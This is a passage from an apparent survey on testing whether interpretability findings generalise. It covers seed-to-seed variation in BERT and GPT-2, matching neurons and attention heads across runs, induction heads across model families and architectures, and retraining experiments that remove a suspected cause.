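The smallest check on a finding's scope is to retrain the same recipe with a different random seed and look for the mechanism in the new model. The new seed changes the starting weights and usually the order of the training text. The check compares the model $(R_0, s_0)$ with $(R_0, s_1)$, $(R_0, s_2)$, and so on. The finding applies to the recipe $R_0$ if the mechanism recurs, and only to the original model if it is missing from the new runs.

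Retraining with a different seed doesn't test whether a finding holds for models built or trained differently. A thousand runs of GPT-2 would very likely all have attention sinks, so researchers would need to study models built differently to learn that the sinks depend on softmax.

### One trained model and the procedure behind it

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish between an artifact, which is one particular trained model, and the procedure that produced it. The procedure is nearly the same as a training recipe and includes the architecture, the training data, the way the starting weights are drawn and the loss function. Thousands of papers describe the behaviour of BERT, but most are based on tests of the same few downloaded copies. Their results hold for those artifacts but may not hold for other models produced by the same procedure.

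Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of the smaller BERT with different starting weights and differently shuffled text. On most standard language tests, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies. It beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a passage. Chance may explain part of this, but the training recipes also differed. The exact text used for the original BERT is not available, and the new models processed longer sequences from the start of training. Isolating the effect of the seed requires repeating the original recipe exactly, which the researchers could not do for BERT.

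Their main example is gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of deciding which person a pronoun refers to. For each BERT, they trained small classifiers on the model's vectors and tested them on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations with male, female or neutral pronouns. They then correlated each classifier's gender bias across occupations with official US statistics on workers' gender in those occupations. A correlation near 0 means the model's choices do not follow these statistics.

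Accuracy hardly varied across the 25 models (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A team that tested only one BERT model could have reported almost no bias or a strong bias, and either report would have been correct for that model.

Sellam and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by training each model for another 50,000 steps on text in which gendered pronouns had been swapped at random. The correlations afterwards lay between 0.0 and 0.4, which overlaps with the original range. Someone who compared an untreated model from one seed with a treated model from another could easily have concluded that the treatment increases bias. Comparing each model with its own treated version avoids this error. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, a statistically significant drop ($p = 0.001$).

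In a second comparison, Sellam and colleagues imagine a researcher with one model of each kind, who measures a bias of 0.35 without treatment, 0.25 after the extra training, and 0.30 in a new model trained on the altered text from the beginning. The researcher would naturally conclude that training from the beginning reduces bias less than extra training does. But when Sellam and colleagues trained 25 models from the beginning, their average bias was 0.192, lower than the average of 0.256 for the models with extra training.

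Whether that difference is real depends on which sources of chance one counts. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, draws 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, allowing repeats, and draws test examples in the same way. For a score that is an average over examples, such as accuracy, each draw gives the estimate

$$\hat{\theta}^{*} = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(x_t^{*}, s_k^{*}),$$

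where $\ell(x, s)$ is the score of the model with seed $s$ on example $x$, the stars mark random draws, and $K$ and $T$ are the numbers of seeds and examples. After 1,000 draws, the $p$-value is the share in which the difference between two procedures has the wrong sign. When Sellam and colleagues redrew only the seeds, the advantage of training from the beginning looked convincing ($p = 0.005$). When they redrew only the 60 occupations, $p$ was 0.053, and when they redrew both it was 0.132. So 25 seeds were enough to rule out an accident of training, but the result could still be an accident of which occupations were in the test.

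### Released sets of seeds

Few researchers can afford to repeat a training run many times. Each of the 25 BERTs took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialized chips, and these models are small by current standards. Most seed tests therefore use sets of runs that others have released. These include the BERTs, ten GPT-2 models from Stanford, and *PolyPythias* (2025), an extension of the Pythia family. Bali, Stanley and colleagues also published the weights of all the models they trained for *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026).

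| Set | Models | Runs per recipe | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT, smaller version | 25 | 25 |
| Stanford GPT-2 | GPT-2 small and medium | 5 | 10 |
| PolyPythias | five Pythia sizes, including 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 10 | 50 |
| Bali and colleagues | 24 small GPT-like designs | 50 | 1,200 |
| Bali and colleagues | GPT-2 small with two optimizers | 5 | 10 |

PolyPythias adds 45 runs to the five existing ones, which partly makes up for Biderman and colleagues' decision not to repeat runs. It covers performance on tests, internal representations and the course of training, and concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

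Those exceptions matter to anyone who studies a single released model, because they can't tell from one run whether it is typical. A small set of seeds can also miss them. If one run in ten were unusual, a set of five seeds would include no unusual runs 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), and a set of 25 would include none 7% of the time ($0.9^{25}$). Someone who finds a property in all five seeds can therefore say that it is common under that training recipe, but hardly that it always appears.

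For the largest models, there is no public set of versions trained with different seeds. To the objection that this makes generality too hard to study, Trott replies that the question is no less important and that many studies need fewer resources. For example, a study of where mechanisms are located in a network does not need snapshots from the middle of training.

### The matching problem

Once researchers have two runs, they need to decide which part of one corresponds to which part of the other. Neuron 12 in one run need not correspond to neuron 12 in the other. A feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of its neurons,

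$$\mathrm{output}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(w^{\mathrm{in}}_j \cdot x + b_j)\, w^{\mathrm{out}}_j + b_{\mathrm{out}},$$

where $w^{\mathrm{in}}_j$ and $w^{\mathrm{out}}_j$ are the input and output weights of neuron $j$ and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. If neurons 12 and 40 trade places and take their weights with them, the sum contains the same terms in a different order, so the network computes exactly the same thing. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per feed-forward layer, and nothing in training favours one order over another. The same holds for the heads within an attention layer.

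Researchers therefore match parts by what they do. The simplest way is to compare a neuron with every neuron in the other run and keep the best match. The best of many thousands of candidates will look fairly similar by luck, so a best-match score needs a baseline. Two neurons in one run can also have the same best match in the other. Paulo and Belrose avoided this by forcing a one-to-one pairing when they compared autoencoders trained with different seeds. A third option is to compare whole layers with a measure that ignores the order of their parts.

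### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

Matching also requires deciding what counts as the same mechanism. Trott borrows an approach from neuroscience, where researchers group cells by their function, genes, timing and connections, even though no two brains are wired identically. He proposes five kinds of correspondence between models.

| Kind | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
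| function | components that do the same job | Models of many sizes have induction heads. |
| position | the same layer, or the same relative depth | Induction heads tend to sit at similar relative depths in different models. |
| development | the same stage of training | Several specialized circuits begin to form after 2 to 10 billion training tokens. |
| relation | the same dependence on other parts | An induction head works together with a previous-token head. |
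| configuration | the same geometric arrangement of weights or vectors | The position vectors of GPT-2 small and of Stanford's copies form a helix. |

Trott illustrates configuration only with a hypothetical claim, but the helix fits his description.

A finding can hold in some of these ways and fail in others. The helix recurred in Stanford's copies, for instance, but its exact shape changed. Trott considers the objection that only function matters, because two circuits that do the same thing are the same. He agrees that function is probably the only necessary condition, but thinks the other kinds add evidence, because two circuits that do the same job, form at the same time and depend on the same parts are more likely to work in the same way. A difference can also be informative. If a circuit forms later in one model than in another, researchers can look for the design difference that causes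 the delay.

### Neurons in five GPT-2 runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in every training run of the same recipe. They varied the random seed because that is the smallest change one can make, so the similarity they found should be roughly the most to expect from larger changes.

They used Stanford's five runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens from the Pile and calculated its correlation with every neuron in the other four runs. For each run, they kept the best match and subtracted a baseline, which was the best correlation they got after replacing the other run's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. If individual neurons were not special units, these mixtures would match as well as the neurons do.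 Averaged over the other runs $M$, the excess correlation of neuron $i$ in run $a$ is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_{j}\rho^{a,m}_{i,j} - \max_{j}\bar{\rho}^{\,a,m}_{i,j}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ the correlation with a random mixture. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four other runs have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and the baseline is 0.25 each time. Its excess correlation is $0.8 - 0.25 = 0.55$. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if this number exceeds 0.5, though they say that no threshold is the right one in principle.

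By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in the 160M Pythia model (1.26%) but much higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%), the model that interpretability researchers study most. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but leave the question open. Size can't explain the whole difference, because the 160M Pythia model has the same shape as GPT-2 small.

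A neuron with a good match in one other run usually had a similarly good match in the rest. For universal neurons, the highest and lowest correlations with their matches in the four other runs differed by only 0.105 on average. The matches also tended to lie at a similar depth.

Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. The other neurons' activations typically formed a bell curve. Many universal neurons, mostly in the first two layers, responded to a single word or piece of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee and colleagues found a universal neuron that responded most to that letter and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical feature such as negation, or a topic such as places in Japan. Looking for neurons that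 recur across seeds is therefore also a way to find ones that are easy to interpret.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also compares how neurons affect the output. The runs are much more alike in this respect, even though most neurons in one run have no close counterpart in another. Some neurons mainly raise the scores of a group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others mainly lower them. In all five runs of GPT-2 medium, the first kind became more common from about the middle of the network, and the second kind abruptly became predominant at the end. Five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

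Gurnee and colleagues also describe neurons with rarer roles, including one in the last layer that seems to make the model less certain of its prediction and another that does the opposite. They confirmed these roles by fixing the neurons' activations, but report doing so in only one run each of GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 small. This is good evidence that such neurons exist in those two models, but weaker evidence that they recur across seeds.

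A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), traced universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% remained universal at later stages. Ablating them raised the loss significantly, and those in the first layer had an especially large effect on the output.

### Attention heads in 26 recipes

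Bali and colleagues asked the same question about attention heads, the parts named in most published circuits. They trained GPT-like models with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and one of two optimizers, both with and without feed-forward layers. They trained each of these 24 combinations with 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens of web text. They also trained GPT-2 small on 9 billion tokens, with five seeds for each optimizer.

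They compared heads by their attention maps, because two runs that process the same prompt produce maps with the same rows and columns. To score a head $h$ in run $m$, they took its maps on a set $P$ of 100 prompts and measured their cosine similarity with the maps of every head $h'$ in the same layer of another run $n$. They kept the best match and averaged over all the other runs:

$$S_h^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{h'}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\!\left(A_h^{m}(p),\, A_{h'}^{n}(p)\right).$$

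Here $A_h^m(p)$ is the attention map written as one long vector, and $N$ is the number of runs. With three runs, a head whose best matches in the other two score 0.9 and 0.7 has a stability of 0.8.

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth and then rose again. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer lay between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Allowing a head to match heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched best with a head at about the same depth, though those in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

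The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of every attention map is the same, and any two heads have a similarity of at least $1/n$ on a prompt of $n$ tokens. This minimum is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the drop may come from the lower minimum. Attention sinks can also raise the score, since two heads that attend almost only to the first token on all 100 prompts would score close to 1 even if they do unrelated things when active.

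Redundancy among heads also raises the stability score. Suppose a layer in run A has one previous-token head and one head that attends to the first token, while the same layer in run B has two previous-token heads. Both heads in run B have a perfect match in run A, so the layer looks fully stable when run B is compared with run A. In the reverse comparison, run A's first-token head has no match. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the same layer are most alike in the early and late layers and least alike in the middle. The lower scores in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect how varied the heads are there, in addition to how much they change between seeds.

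Weight decay made heads more stable. Bali and colleagues had noticed that layers with larger query weights were less stable, a pattern that held in all 18 recipes with at least four layers, though in one the correlation was almost zero. They therefore retrained every model with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer with weight decay. Stability clearly improved in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward layers, while perplexity stayed nearly the same. The GPT-2 small comparison isolates the effect of weight decay less well, because the AdamW runs also had twice the learning rate. The smaller models used the same learning rate for both optimizers, so their effect probably comes from weight decay.

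The amount of variation between seeds can therefore depend on the training recipe. Heads that barely change between seeds under one recipe could vary more under another optimizer setting, even with no visible effect on the model's performance.

Bali and colleagues also removed single heads and measured how much perplexity rose. They conclude in their abstract that unstable heads matter more in later layers, which would make general circuits harder to find there, but the evidence is weak. They describe the correlations within each layer as small and noisy. They also set the removed heads' output to zero, which removes any constant that later layers rely on and may trigger backup heads.

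Finally, they compared the residual stream across runs with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which computes how similar each pair of inputs is within each run, then measures how well the two runs' similarities agree. Rotating or uniformly rescaling one run's vectors does not change the result, so individual coordinates don't need to be matched. The residual stream was consistently more stable than the attention heads, and the optimizer made little difference. However, the two stability scores come from different measures, so the size of the gap between them has no clear meaning.

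### Previous-token heads in nine Pythia seeds

Trott studied one kind of head and asked in which of his five ways it corresponds across seeds. He chose heads that attend mainly to the preceding token because they are simple and plainly useful for predicting text, so they should appear even in small models. He used nine seeds of the Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and ran each at 16 points in training on sentences from ten English stories. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is its average attention to the preceding token,

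$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,\,i-1).$$

In every model, the highest score of any head began to climb at about step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in these scores across all seeds and sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed faster and reached higher scores. Models of the same size trained with different seeds followed almost identical paths, with an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 between models of different sizes.

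The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same step and then level off will correlate strongly. The starting point, which was the same in all the stories, is better evidence. However, Trott had few snapshots after step 1,000, so he could measure the later part of the climb only roughly.

The layer where the heads appeared was less consistent. It varied between seeds (in the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others) and even more between model sizes, with some tendency towards the middle of the network. Trott describes the heads as systematic in "*when* but not *where*" they appear.

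He selected the heads by their attention patterns and did not test how they affect the model's predictions, so the study shows where the heads are and how they develop, but not what they do. It also covers only the Pythia models, and the shared timing could come from something in how they were trained.

### Which descriptions survive retraining

These results seem to conflict. Only a few percent of neurons have a close counterpart in other seeds, while the residual stream is stable and previous-token heads form on schedule. They fit together once it is clear what each study compared. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which two networks can be alike:

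- Functional: they give the same outputs, such as the same predictions for the next token.
- Algorithmic: they reach the outputs by the same steps. For example, two transformers trained to sort strings may or may not learn the same sorting method.
- Representational: their internal vectors contain the same information, such as each token's position in the text.
- Implementation: their individual neurons or heads do the same specialized jobs.

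The runs differ most in implementation, which the neuron and head comparisons test, and agree more in representation, which the residual-stream comparison tests. Trott's timing result and the pattern of neurons that raise or lower scores concern kinds of components rather than individual ones, and both were consistent across runs.

One reason for this difference is that the training loss depends only on the network's output, not on which neuron does which job. Suppose run A has four neurons that each track one of four unrelated features, with activations $f_1$ to $f_4$ of equal spread. In run B, each of four neurons computes half of a sum such as $f_1 + f_2 - f_3 - f_4$, with different signs for each neuron. Ignoring the nonlinear function, every neuron in run B has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with every neuron in run A. After subtracting any baseline above zero, none of them passes the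 threshold for a universal neuron. Yet the two sets of neurons contain the same information, because one is a rotation of the other, and CKA would give them a perfect score.

A researcher who has studied one run can make a claim more likely to hold by describing a type of component instead of a specific one. "Head 6 of layer 4 moves names" is a claim about one trained model, and Tigges and colleagues saw a head in the 160M Pythia model stop moving names partway through training. "Models trained with this recipe develop name-mover heads" is more likely to hold for a new seed, but it could still fail, so someone has to check. Some specific components do recur across seeds, such as the few universal neurons.

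Behaviour can also vary more than this pattern suggests. In the gender bias results, the 25 BERTs had nearly the same accuracy at resolving pronouns, but their bias ranged from almost none to strong. The accuracy probably depends on general skills that help a model predict masked words. Training on that task gives much weaker guidance on which of two people an ambiguous pronoun refers to, so the starting weights and the order of the training text may determine which person the model picks. Trott likewise expects the most general mechanisms to be those closely tied to the training objective, such as keeping track of earlier tokens.

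## Comparing model families and removing a suspected cause

Tests with different seeds cover only one training recipe. To test whether a finding extends further, researchers look for it in models from other families. If they suspect a component causes it, they can also train new models without that component. Comparisons between families are easy to misread because widely studied models share many components.

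### Shared ancestry

Suppose a researcher notices that GPT-2 handles a certain string strangely, then sees the same thing in GPT-J and Phi-2. Three different organizations built these models, but all three models use GPT-2's vocabulary. If the vocabulary causes the behaviour, GPT-J and Phi-2 would likely show it too, so the three results amount to little more than one observation.

Testing another model is more informative when the competing explanations make more different predictions about it. Suppose a researcher considers it equally likely that all language models show a behaviour and that only models with GPT-2's vocabulary do. GPT-J uses that vocabulary, so the probability that it shows the behaviour might be 0.95 under both explanations, and seeing the behaviour there leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Llama 2 has its own vocabulary, so the probability might be 0.95 under the first explanation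 and 0.05 under the second. Seeing the behaviour in Llama 2 would move the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of the first explanation.

The table lists some features that widely studied models share. The information on Llama, Qwen and Pythia comes mainly from their developers' papers. Land and Bartolo identified the vocabularies of GPT-J, Phi-2, OLMo and StableLM2, and Choe and colleagues described the origins of the DeepSeek models.

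| Shared part | Origin | Models that have it |
|---|---|---|
| vocabulary | GPT-2 | GPT-J, Phi-2 |
| vocabulary | GPT-NeoX | Pythia, OLMo v1.7 |
| vocabulary, with changes | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Qwen, Llama 3, StableLM2 |
| training text | the Pile | GPT-J, Pythia |
| pre-norm layers, rotary encoding and SwiGLU | first version of Llama | Llama 2, Qwen |
| weights at the start of distillation | Qwen or Llama | DeepSeek's distilled models |
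| outputs to imitate | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's distilled models |

Whether two models count as independent depends on the question. Pythia and OLMo v1.7 count as one observation for a claim about tokenizers and two for a claim about data, while GPT-J and Pythia count as two for tokenizers and one for data. Distillation can also make models less independent, and it is easy to overlook because a model can learn another model's quirks from its outputs even if their designs and vocabularies differ.

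Nearly all current model families are also trained with an Adam-type optimizer to predict the next token, so a survey of families cannot rule out either as a cause, just as it could not rule out softmax as the cause of attention sinks.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are among the best examples of a mechanism that recurs across families. An induction head continues a phrase that has occurred before. Take a text that mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later contains another "Mrs", and treat each word as one token for simplicity. It works in two steps:

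1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information to the vector of "Dursley" that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches tokens that came after a "Mrs". The head attends to "Dursley" and raises its score as the next token.

An induction head can complete any repeated pair of tokens, including random ones, so it does not depend on a stored list of common phrases. It also causes errors. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, in which "Mrs Potter" first appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". Once the models had induction heads, they became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they predicted "Dursley" again.

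Researchers find these heads with a sequence of $s$ random tokens followed by the same tokens again. In the version that Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use, the prefix-matching score is the average attention from each repeated token to the token that came after its first occurrence:

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A_{s+i,\,i+1}.$$

For the sequence K L M N K L M, the score averages the attention from the second K to the first L, from the second L to the first M, and from the second M to N. If these weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

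Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 models through training, ranging from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In the models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text, measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. A loss that is 0.4 lower means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability. One-layer models never developed induction heads and hardly improved on this measure, as expected, since the mechanism needs two heads in successive layers.

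Olsson and colleagues also removed individual attention heads from the small models. In the small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the improvement in prediction from longer preceding text came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no results from removing heads in the large models.

The 34 models provide far fewer than 34 independent observations, because one laboratory trained them all, once each, on similar data, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The researchers retrained the small models on a collection of books and saw the same abrupt change, which makes the dataset an unlikely cause. For the large models, they had only about 15 snapshots, so they could not establish the exact timing of events. They also point out that the change might be the moment when a model learns to combine heads across layers, which could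 produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

Studies of other model families fill some of these gaps. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerge in most Pythia models soon after about 2 billion training tokens. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small open models scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for prefix matching, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. These results are good evidence that transformers with at least two layers develop induction heads, whoever trains them.

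Induction heads perform the same function across model families, but the steps behind it can differ. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2 that uses position embeddings. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The Anthropic models cannot do this because they do not add positions to the residual stream. GPT-2 small probably does not depend on this mechanism alone, since it still copied strings in the right order when researchers averaged its position embeddings in groups.

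### How much induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning means using earlier text to make better predictions, including picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. As evidence, they described heads in their 40-layer model that copy random sequences but also do more abstract things. One attends to the matching word in a translation, and another attends to earlier lines that follow the same pattern as the current one, with about 65% of its attention on the right places. They say their evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

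Later work narrows the claim. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which trigger a task that the prompt demonstrates. The two groups did not overlap in seven of its twelve models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, so the two groups may be related. *Reading Without a Reader* adds a warning about ablations. In the 70M Pythia model, removing the best induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, but removing the feed-forward block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

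*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models of several sizes on artificial token sequences. With their induction heads removed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. Induction heads clearly matter for this task in these trained models, but the test does not show whether a model trained without them would have developed the ability to learn tasks in context.

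### Architectures without attention

Mamba and RWKV read text through a running summary instead of attention, so comparing them with transformers tests whether a finding depends on attention. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, removed most of the other differences by training a Pythia-style transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model, with 130 to 169 million parameters, on the same text in the same order with the same tokenizer. They used six seeds for each.

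They then compared the models' predictions for about 78,000 words in context with simple statistics of the training text, such as a word's overall frequency (its unigram probability) and its probability given the four words before it (its 5-gram probability). In all three architectures, predictions first followed word frequencies and then moved towards the statistics of longer and longer phrases. From step 80 onwards, different models' predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures.

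Some of this agreement is expected. Word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions at the peak, and any model that learns word frequencies will agree with others that do. The runs were also short. In 4,000 steps of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the models saw about 2.1 billion tokens, which is roughly when transformers begin to form induction heads. Michaelov and colleagues show that the architectures behave alike early in training, but did not examine the models' internal mechanisms.

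Models that behave alike can work differently inside. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found this in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, where they trained small models of several architectures to look up the value paired with a key. In the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the right answer is 3, the value that followed C. They replaced the key with a different token, which usually made the model fail. Then they restored the original vector at one token, at the start of the second layer, and checked whether the right answer returned.

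If restoring the vector at the value brings the answer back, the first layer has already attached the key to its value, as in induction. If restoring it at the final C brings the answer back, the first layer has already looked up the answer. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for models of width 256. Based is a hybrid that alternates a simplified form of attention with short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it.

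| Model | Unchanged | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at final C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

Mamba performed the whole task in one layer. Its short convolution usually moved information about the key to the next key in the sequence, and a later part of the same layer retrieved the answer. Arora and colleagues count this as induction because the model still links the key and value before it retrieves the answer. By a stricter definition, which requires the link to be stored at the value, it is a different mechanism.

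Mamba failed to learn the task when it was retrained without the convolution. On a second task, in which keys and values need not be adjacent, it learned without the convolution and used two-layer induction like a transformer. The mechanism therefore depended on both the architecture and the task. These are small models trained on artificial data, so the results show what the architectures can learn rather than what a full-size Mamba language model does.

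Evidence from Mamba models trained on language is more limited. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports that most sparse autoencoder features are similar in Mamba and a transformer, and that both use the same induction algorithm apart from an offset of one token. Its comparison of the circuits is qualitative. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges. It measures induction by the similarity of internal states at matching positions of a repeated sequence. Both positions have the same input token, so some similarity would occur even without copying.

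### The logic of a retraining experiment

A comparison of existing families can suggest a cause, but the families differ in too many ways to confirm it. In a retraining experiment, researchers train one model with the original recipe and another with only the suspected component changed. They then check whether the new model still shows the effect and whether it performs as well as the original.

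If removing $c$ eliminates the effect and performance holds up, $c$ is necessary for the effect in that recipe. Experiments of this kind tied attention sinks to softmax without gates, separated sinks from massive activations by changing the normalization, and traced uneven embedding tables to Adam. If the effect stays, $c$ is not necessary, though it may still contribute. An effect with two causes, each enough by itself, will survive the removal of either one. If the effect disappears and the model gets much worse, the result is ambiguous, as with the RoBERTa model that lost both its outliers and its ability to use word order.

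The reverse experiment adds the component to a recipe that lacks it. One-layer transformers have no earlier head to record the previous token, so Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key of every token with that of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. With this change, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement they had lacked, and two-layer models showed it earlier than unmodified ones. This supports the view that the improvement depends on being able to match the previous token. It is weaker evidence about large models, which can already match the previous token in other ways.

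Şahin and colleagues left the architecture intact and removed the reason to learn induction. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters in the Pythia configuration, each on 41.7 billion tokens. For one of them, the loss left out every token that the model could have predicted by finding an earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying what followed it. These made up 31.7% of the tokens.

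| Measure | Ordinary training | Copyable tokens left out |
|---|---|---|
| heads that ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| accuracy on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| the same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A typical task shows pairs such as "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing" and asks for the capital of Egypt. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples, and a model can do well partly by copying. The last row removes that advantage.

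To check that the missing copying ability was not a side effect of training on fewer tokens, the researchers also trained a third model with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model trained without copyable tokens.

This is strong evidence that the abrupt formation of many induction heads is not required for these abilities, at least at this size. One strong prefix-matching head remained, so the experiment does not show that a model could have these abilities without any such heads. Accuracy was also low for both models, around 4% to 6% on translation.

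*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) approaches the same question by giving models another way to copy. Models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in copying component copied repeated sequences better than ordinary models and had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15. Induction heads therefore seem to be how transformers usually meet a common need to copy, and fewer form when the design meets that need in another way. Similarly, fewer attention sinks form when gates meet the need that sinks usually serve.

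### What retraining adds to ablation, and what it costs

Ablating a component tests whether a trained model relies on it. The other weights adapted to the component during training, so removing it can break later layers that depend on its output or cause backup heads to compensate. Retraining the model without the component shows whether training needs it to reach the same result, because the other weights can adapt to its absence. Ablation is still necessary to find out which parts a particular released model uses, because the retrained model is a different network.

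The disadvantage is the amount of computation required. Arora and colleagues trained about 200 small models for each experiment, each taking half an hour to five hours, and used less than 10,000 GPU-hours in total. With 1-billion-parameter models, Şahin and colleagues had to limit computation, so they stopped the random control after a quarter of the training and took their main results from one seed. Two further seeds gave similar trends, but those runs used different hardware and number formats.

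Small runs take less compute, but their results may not hold for large models. A run may end before the effect forms. For example, a transformer trained on 1 billion tokens may have no induction heads under any training recipe. Larger models also have more parts that can do the same job, which may be why the 3-billion-parameter model was less affected by the removal of its induction heads than the smaller ones. A change that is harmless in a small model can also become harmful in a larger one, as sigmoid attention did. Repeating the experiment at a second size helps detect such problems. Şahin and colleagues did so at 2.8 billion parameters and saw similar trends.

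### One finding through seven checks

In an invented example, a researcher studies GPT-2 small on 500 news sentences that open with a quotation. From tokens inside the quotation, head 7 of layer 5 puts 70% of its attention on the opening quotation mark. In a late layer, the vectors of tokens inside quotations have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other and 0.80 with those of tokens outside. The researcher's draft claims that language models have a head that tracks open quotations, and that they represent being inside a quotation as a direction.

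To test whether the tokenizer is the cause, the researcher replaces the straight quotation marks with curly ones. GPT-2's tokenizer splits each curly mark into two tokens. If the head stopped working, the researcher would have to narrow the claim to "Head 7 of layer 5 in GPT-2 small attends to the token for a straight quotation mark." Suppose instead that the head still works.

Suppose a head seems to attend to quotation marks, but the mark is the first token in every test sentence, which is where attention sinks form. The researcher can check for a sink by putting an unrelated sentence in front. If the head then attends to the new first token instead of the mark, the correct description is "This head attends to the first token, which was a quotation mark in the test sentences." If attention to the mark instead falls from 70% to 45%, part of the original figure came from a sink, and the paper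 should report 45%.

The researcher removes the few outlier coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2's late layers and measures again. The two similarities are now 0.31 and 0.30, so they no longer support a quotation direction. The researcher drops that half of the claim and keeps the part about attention.

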